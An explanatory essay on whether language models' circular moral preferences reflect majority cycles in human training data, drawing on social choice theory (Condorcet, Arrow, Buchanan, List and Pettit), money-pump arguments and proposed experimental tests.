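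The people who wrote a model's training text are much harder to identify than a country's voters. Nobody chose them to represent a population, some of them wrote far more than others, and different people may have written about different pairs. The annotators who gave feedback on the model's replies are another group. If a model's cycle does not match the majority preferences of American adults, it may still match those of the writers or the annotators.

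Researchers could reduce this problem by looking for triples on which many groups, such as people of different countries, ages and levels of education, have the same majority cycle. If most people in every group prefer A to B, so do most people in any mixture of the groups. This holds even if one mixture wrote about A and B and another wrote about B and C. The researchers would not need to know how much each group contributed to the training text, but they would still have to assume that a group's writers share its majority view.

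### A decisive test

The ideal test would use sets of three moral options on which the majority's preferences are circular but each person's are not. To find such sets, researchers would ask the same people to compare every pair in a large collection of moral options, and repeat the questions to check that each person's preferences are transitive. Good candidates would be options that appeal to different principles, each of which a large group of people puts first.

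The researchers would then need to confirm the cycles with new participants, because a search for something rare turns up many flukes. If 0.1% of 10,000 triples had a real majority cycle and chance created a false one in another 0.5%, the search would find 10 real cycles and 50 false ones.

Next they would ask a language model the questions many times, using both orders of the options and several wordings. They would ask each question in a separate conversation in some runs and all three in the same conversation in others.

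The table shows what the four routes from a population to a model's answers predict for a population in which 40% rank the options ABC, 35% BCA and 25% CAB. As before, the majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The final row is for a model whose answers are only noise.

| How the model answers | Most frequent answers over many runs | Circular answers in one run, separate conversations | Circular answers in one run, same conversation |
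|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the most common answer | Cycle in the same direction as people's | 100% | 100% |
| Draws each answer separately | Cycle in the same direction as people's | 33% | 33% |
| Keeps one person's outlook for each conversation | Cycle in the same direction as people's | 33% | 0% |
| Follows a single score for each option | Borda ranking, BAC | 0% | 0% |
| Tosses a coin | No link with people's direction | 25% | 25% |

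The 33% consists of 29% in the same direction as people's and 4% in the opposite direction, whereas coin tosses would produce 12.5% in each. On 20 such triples, a model that always gave the most common answer would match people's direction every time, while one that tossed a coin for each question would match it on two or three.

A habit of preferring the first option would not usually favour the direction of people's circular preferences either, if the researchers averaged over both orders. A reward-trained model could still match that direction if it scored the options separately for each question.

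Even a perfect match with the majority would not rule out that the model judges as a single person might. In the hospital example, the fourth person judges each pair by its most obvious difference and has exactly the same circular preferences as the majority of the other three. A model could do this without having learned anything about how many people hold each view. It also wouldn't need to have learned this to pick whichever option is better on most criteria, as May thought some of his students did.

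To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would need a second group of triples. The options would differ on the same kinds of criteria, but one principle would dominate most people's judgment, so the majority's preferences would be transitive. For example, patient A might be a child and the other two patients very old, and most people might put A first. On these triples, a model that copies the majority would not give circular answers, but one that counts criteria still would.

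Researchers could also train copies of a small model on the choices of invented people, as Maura-Rivero and colleagues did with colours. The majority's cycle would run one way in the training data for half the copies and the opposite way for the rest. If the copies' cycles reversed along with the majority's, the training data would have to be the cause. This would show only that a small model can learn a majority cycle, so it would not replace the test on real moral choices.

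### What the choice proportions can add

Finding enough human majority cycles may be difficult, but the proportions of people who choose each option can provide evidence without them. In *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, every participant's choices fit the random utility model. If the same is true of everyone in a population, the population's overall proportions must fit too, because averaging preserves the fit. The choices of any language model that reproduces those proportions exactly must then also fit.

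This gives a test of exact copying that doesn't require knowing the population's proportions. Only 13 of the 60 sets of choices in the test by Wasson and colleagues fit the random utility model. The other 47 cannot exactly copy the choices of a single population whose members all have transitive preferences.

The argument assumes that people's preferences are transitive, and the evidence for that comes from 28 people whose answers were probably pooled over different situations. In the experiment by Voorhoeve and colleagues, about 35% of participants made circular choices of the predicted kind. A population that includes such people can break the triangle inequality, but only by a limited amount. If the left side is 1.06, at least 6% must have circular preferences on that triple. The size of each violation is therefore more informative than the number of sets that fail.

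A slight bias toward the first option can also make a model fail even if it has learned the population's preferences well. Suppose a model has learned the hospital group's proportions perfectly, except that it is 10 percentage points too likely to choose whichever patient appears first. If A appears before B, B before C, and A before C, the left side of the inequality is 0.77 + 0.77 − 0.43, or about 1.10. With every pair reversed, it is 0.57 + 0.57 − 0.23, or about 0.90. The average of the two orders is exactly 1, the same as for the people. Wasson and colleagues tested each order separately. That is the right way to check whether a model's actual choices are coherent, but it is a harsh test of whether the model has learned a population's views.

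A model can also violate the triangle inequality because it is more decisive than the population, even when the majority's preferences are transitive. Suppose 60% of a population rank the options ABC, 20% BCA and 20% CAB. Then 80% prefer A to B, 80% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer A to C, which just satisfies the inequality. If training squares the odds on every pair, 4 to 1 becomes 16 to 1, and 1.5 to 1 becomes 2.25 to 1. The model's probabilities are then 94%, 94% and 69%, and the left side of the inequality rises from its limit of 1 to 1.19. The model's most frequent answer on each pair still matches the population's, but no mixture of rankings can produce its probabilities.

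This could explain many of the failures, because at least 23 of the 60 sets fit a single ranking but not the random utility model. Making a model more decisive in this way never changes which answer is more likely, so it can't explain the 24 sets whose more likely answers contained a cycle, unless the population's majority was also circular.

The models might also fit poorly because different mixes of people write about different pairs. So the poor fit is strong evidence that the models don't exactly copy one consistent population, but only weak evidence against the broader idea that human disagreement causes some of their cycles. A researcher could average the two orders within each block and measure the size of the remaining violations. Large violations would be harder to explain even if the models copied the population only approximately.

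## Whether a cycle is a fault in a person and not in a group

If a model's circular preferences matched the majority's, in the same triples and the same direction, researchers would have a good idea of where the circles came from, but they would still have to decide whether to object to them. We would probably think a doctor with circular preferences was confused, but in the hospital example the majority has the same preferences and nobody in the group is confused.

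### The money pump

In economics and decision theory, the leading argument that rational preferences must be transitive is the money pump. Muñoz (2022), in *Sources of transitivity*, cites an early version from 1955. A hypothetical doctor prefers treating patient A to treating patient B, B to C, and C to A. Patient C is scheduled for treatment, and an administrator charges the doctor $100 for each change to the schedule. The doctor cares enough about each preference to pay that much.

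1. The administrator offers to treat B instead of C. The doctor prefers B, and pays.
2. The administrator offers to treat A instead of B. The doctor prefers A, and pays.
3. The administrator offers to treat C instead of A. The doctor prefers C, and pays.

Patient C is due to get the treatment again, the doctor has lost $300, and the administrator can start over. A doctor who ranked the patients would stop paying once the top-ranked patient was scheduled.

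The doctor could escape by looking ahead. Suppose there are only three offers, and refusing one ends the series. The doctor knows they would accept the third offer, so accepting the second would lead back to C. They prefer B to C, so they refuse the second offer and keep B. They have paid once, for a patient they prefer to the one they started with.

So people with circular preferences don't have to lose money. But foresight does not help the doctor choose when all three patients are available, because whichever patient they pick, they would rather treat one of the others.

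The pump also works on groups. Suppose the three people from the hospital example run the schedule with a shared budget and vote on each offer. Every offer passes by two votes to one, so they pay three times and end up with patient C and $300 less. All three think this is worse than where they began. If such a loss shows that a person is irrational, we need a reason why it doesn't show the same about a group.

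### Buchanan and Arrow

The economist James Buchanan argued in *Social Choice, Democracy, and Free Markets* (1954) that a group cannot be irrational, because only something that makes choices can be, and a group makes no choices apart from those of its members. He thought that calling a group irrational meant treating it as an organism with a mind of its own. Econlib's *Individual Rationality in Social Choice*, a chapter from a later book by Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, likewise treats the individual participant as the only real decision-maker.

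Buchanan even saw an advantage in majority cycles. If a new majority can always overturn the last decision, no majority can impose its will permanently, and a society can try out policies and replace them. This argument defends cycles in tax policy better than cycles in how a hospital uses its only course of treatment, because the hospital can't reverse its decision once the treatment is given.

He was criticizing Kenneth Arrow, who had required a group's preferences to be transitive like a person's. Arrow answered in the 1963 edition of *Social Choice and Individual Values* that this requirement is meant to keep the final choice from depending on the path that leads to it, and doesn't assume that a group has a mind.

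Suppose the hospital group votes between two of the patients, and then between the winner and the third. If the first vote is between A and B, A wins but then loses to C, who gets the treatment. If the first vote is between B and C, the treatment goes to A, and if it is between C and A, it goes to B. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore choose the patient, which is a defect in the procedure whether or not the group is an agent.

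Buchanan could accept this and still say that nobody has been irrational. The harder problem is that every alternative to majority voting has a cost too. Arrow's theorem, as List and Pettit (2004), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, set it out, concerns methods that turn people's rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. No such method can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
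- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

The Borda count breaks the third condition, because moving a third option up or down people's lists can change which of the other two ranks higher. Majority voting meets all four conditions but does not always produce a ranking. A group may reasonably prefer an occasional cycle to a method that breaks one of the conditions.

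### Groups that have to act as one

List and Pettit compare Condorcet's paradox with a problem that can arise in a court. Under the law, a defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. Three judges vote as follows:

| | Valid contract? | Broken? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second judge | Yes | No | No |
| Third judge | No | Yes | No |
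| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions for liability and still rejects liability. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting method can guarantee consistent group judgments if it allows every consistent set of individual judgments, counts everyone equally, and settles each question by the same rule, using only the votes on that question.

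A court can't leave the contradiction in place, because it has to issue a decision with reasons that support it. It could avoid the contradiction by voting on the contract and the breach and then applying the law to the results, which would make the defendant liable. It could also avoid it by voting only on liability, and then the defendant would win.

In a later book, *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit argue that some groups are agents in their own right. Such a group forms judgments and goals, acts on them, and organises itself to keep them consistent. If they are right, Buchanan's argument holds for people who merely answer the same survey, but not for a court, or for a hospital committee that has to adopt a policy and defend it to patients. Whether someone has to act on the combined judgment matters more than how many people are behind it.

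### One person with several values

The line between people and groups also blurs from the other side, because one person can combine several values in the way that an electorate combines votes. Suppose the three patients differ as follows:

| | Age | Risk of dying this month if untreated | Time waited |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 20% | 11 weeks |
| B | 70 | 22% | 10 weeks |
| C | 75 | 21% | 12 weeks |

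A doctor could compare patients two at a time and choose the one with the stronger claim on at least two of the three criteria, age, waiting time and risk. A beats B on age and waiting time, B beats C on age and risk, and C beats A on risk and waiting time. The doctor's preferences are circular for the same reason a majority's can be, with criteria in place of voters. May explained the circular answers of 17 of his students in this way. If the group's cycle is not a fault because it comes from combining consistent rankings, the doctor's cycle doesn't seem to be a fault either.

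Muñoz uses Condorcet's paradox to make this point about values and also gives the main reply to it. The method counts how many criteria favour each option but ignores by how much. The doctor would treat C before A because of differences of one week and one percentage point, even though A is 67 years younger.

Critics have made the same complaint about majority voting since Condorcet's time, but voting is easier to defend. People have a claim to an equal say, and it is hard to establish that one person's preference is stronger than another's. Arrow thought that adding up different people's utilities made no sense. A doctor's criteria have no claim to equal treatment, and the doctor can usually tell that 67 years matter more than a week. The same defence would apply to the doctor only if the doctor could not compare one value with another.

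Other ways of combining values are harder to dismiss. Muñoz discusses a case in which the philosopher Larry Temkin was deciding whether to put a fireplace in his new house. A basic one cost $800 and seemed worth it. A better one cost $300 more, and the extra comfort seemed worth that too. But $1,100 seemed too much for any fireplace, so he preferred none to the better one.

A moral version involves 100 possible populations. Each has ten times as many people as the one before, with slightly worse lives, so the average quality of life falls from 100 in the first to 1 in the last. Someone might judge by total wellbeing when the averages are fairly close, and by the average when they are at least 99 points apart. This person prefers each population to the one before it but prefers the first to the last. Muñoz considers this rule vastly more plausible than a majority vote among criteria. Voorhoeve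 and colleagues found circular choices with a similar structure in their health experiment, where a large difference in health overrides a consideration that decides between closer options.

According to Muñoz, almost every philosopher who discusses whether "better than" is transitive thinks it is. It must be transitive if each option has an overall value that fits on a single scale and stays the same whatever the option is compared with. Temkin questions whether values stay the same from one comparison to the next. Muñoz shows that even fixed values can produce a cycle if they have several dimensions and we don't simply add them up.

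Sometimes circular choices are clearly correct. Muñoz takes from Temkin three dice with these faces:

- A: 6, 6, 6, 2, 2, 2
- B: 5, 5, 4, 3, 3, 2
- C: 6, 4, 3, 3, 3, 3

If ties are ignored, die A beats die B at odds of 6 to 5, B beats C at 14 to 13, and C beats A at 6 to 5. A gambler should therefore bet on A against B, B against C, and C against A. The gambler only wants to beat the other die, so the value of a die depends on which die it is up against. If the strength of a patient's claim also depended on which other patient they were compared with, circular judgments about pairs of patients could all be correct, but they still wouldn't settle which of the three the hospital should treat.

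Condorcet's paradox may even arise in morality itself. On some theories, what is morally better depends on what a community of idealised advisers would prefer. Adler (2016) asks in *Aggregating Moral Preferences* what the moral facts would be if these advisers disagreed. If a third of them held each of the three hospital rankings and the majority view determined the moral facts, treating A would be morally better than treating B, B better than C, and C better than A. A person whose judgments matched those facts would have circular preferences. Anyone who finds this absurd could reject such theories or combine the advisers' rankings by a method other than majority voting.

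### A model as an adviser

Wasson and colleagues want transitivity in a model because they think moral competence requires it, not for a reason involving money. They take the distinction between moral performance and moral competence from a 2026 *Nature* paper by Haas and colleagues. Performance means giving morally appropriate answers, and competence means giving them because of the relevant moral considerations. Wasson and colleagues treat the ability to weigh values as part of competence and argue that weighing requires a ranking. A model with circular answers might defend each one well, but it cannot have reached them all by picking the option with the higher degree of wrongness.

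This conclusion follows if weighing means giving each option a single degree of wrongness. But a doctor who counts criteria also takes every value into account, and so does someone who lets large differences override small ones. A cycle therefore doesn't prove that a model ignored the moral content of the question. An answer that reverses when the two situations swap places is better evidence that it did.

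A model that advises a hospital is in much the same position as the court, because someone has to act on what it recommends. Suppose three doctors each ask it about a different pair of patients, and it recommends A over B, B over C, and C over A. The hospital can't follow all three recommendations. Whichever patient it treats first, the model will have recommended one of the others over them.

Learning that the public is divided in the same way would not help that patient. It would explain the advice without making it more usable, just as a doctor's confusing education might explain circular preferences without justifying them. The model is also in a worse position than the doctor facing the money pump. If each question comes in a new conversation, the model can't look ahead, because it has no information showing that the question belongs to a series.

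Public opinion would better excuse the model's circular answers if the model only reported it, since two thirds of people can prefer A to B while two thirds prefer B to C and two thirds prefer C to A. The problem arises when the model recommends the majority's choice in each pair.

### A model for people who disagree

Millions of people with different moral outlooks may use the same model, and a single ranking would fit some of those outlooks and conflict with others. According to Wasson and colleagues, Haas and colleagues argue that models with many users should accommodate several sets of moral commitments at once instead of holding one consistent set. The university news site UAB Reporter (2026), which interviewed one of the paper's authors, calls this a "problem of pluralism" and says that because morality varies across cultures and areas of life, researchers may need tests designed for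 particular cultures.

*Governing AI through character*, a study of documents published by the AI company Anthropic, uses the term "moral compression" for turning conflicting moral views into one principle, score or ordered list. Compression makes it possible to train and evaluate a model, but it raises a concern about who decides, because the company that does it also determines what happens to the disagreement. Models tend towards majority opinion even without an official list. However, Russo and colleagues substantially reduced the gap between models and people by prompting models to consider a wider range of values.

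But other researchers think that disagreement makes consistency more important. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans argue in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) that people legitimately want different things from AI systems, so we need minimum standards that don't depend on whose values are right. For example, a model should give the same verdict when only the wording changes, and its verdict should not switch back and forth as the stakes rise. They did not test for cycles, but they consider cyclical preferences an unambiguous sign of incoherence. In *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar also recommend assessing models for reasonableness and consistency instead of comparing their verdicts with a supposed moral truth.

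The two positions are compatible if each outlook a model can adopt has to be consistent. A hospital that puts the youngest patients first and another that puts the sickest first could both get coherent advice from the same model. A researcher who pooled the model's answers to both might find a cycle, but neither hospital would be worse off.

The positions conflict over a model that is supposed to reflect the public's disagreement in its answers. Libert and colleagues include decisiveness among their minimum standards, and a model fails it by choosing each of two actions about half the time. A model that perfectly reproduced people's views would therefore fail on a question that splits the public evenly. The standard suits a system that acts for a particular organisation, but it favours models that advise over models that represent the public.

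Representing many outlooks doesn't justify every cycle either. A model that always chose A over B, B over C, and C over A would represent nobody in the hospital group, because each person rejects one of those answers. Most of the sets of choices that Wasson and colleagues collected violate the random utility model, so no mixture of consistent outlooks fits them exactly.

A divided public also doesn't explain why rewording a question should change the answer. Libert and colleagues placed nine leading models in three simulated jobs, such as monitoring a chemical plant with a leak, and paraphrased each situation in five ways without altering anything morally relevant. In the most extreme case, paraphrasing shifted the share of runs in which a model took a particular action by 99 percentage points. A model that changes its verdict this easily is an unreliable adviser and doesn't represent a range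 of moral views.

Wasson and colleagues suggest that a single, consistent ranking may be the right aim in high-stakes settings with a protocol. A hospital that has already decided how to rank patients wants the model to follow that ranking, since varied answers would only lead to similar patients being treated differently. Where no protocol exists, someone still has to choose the ranking. A model could help by explaining the three rankings and the reasons for each, and leaving the choice to the people accountable for it.
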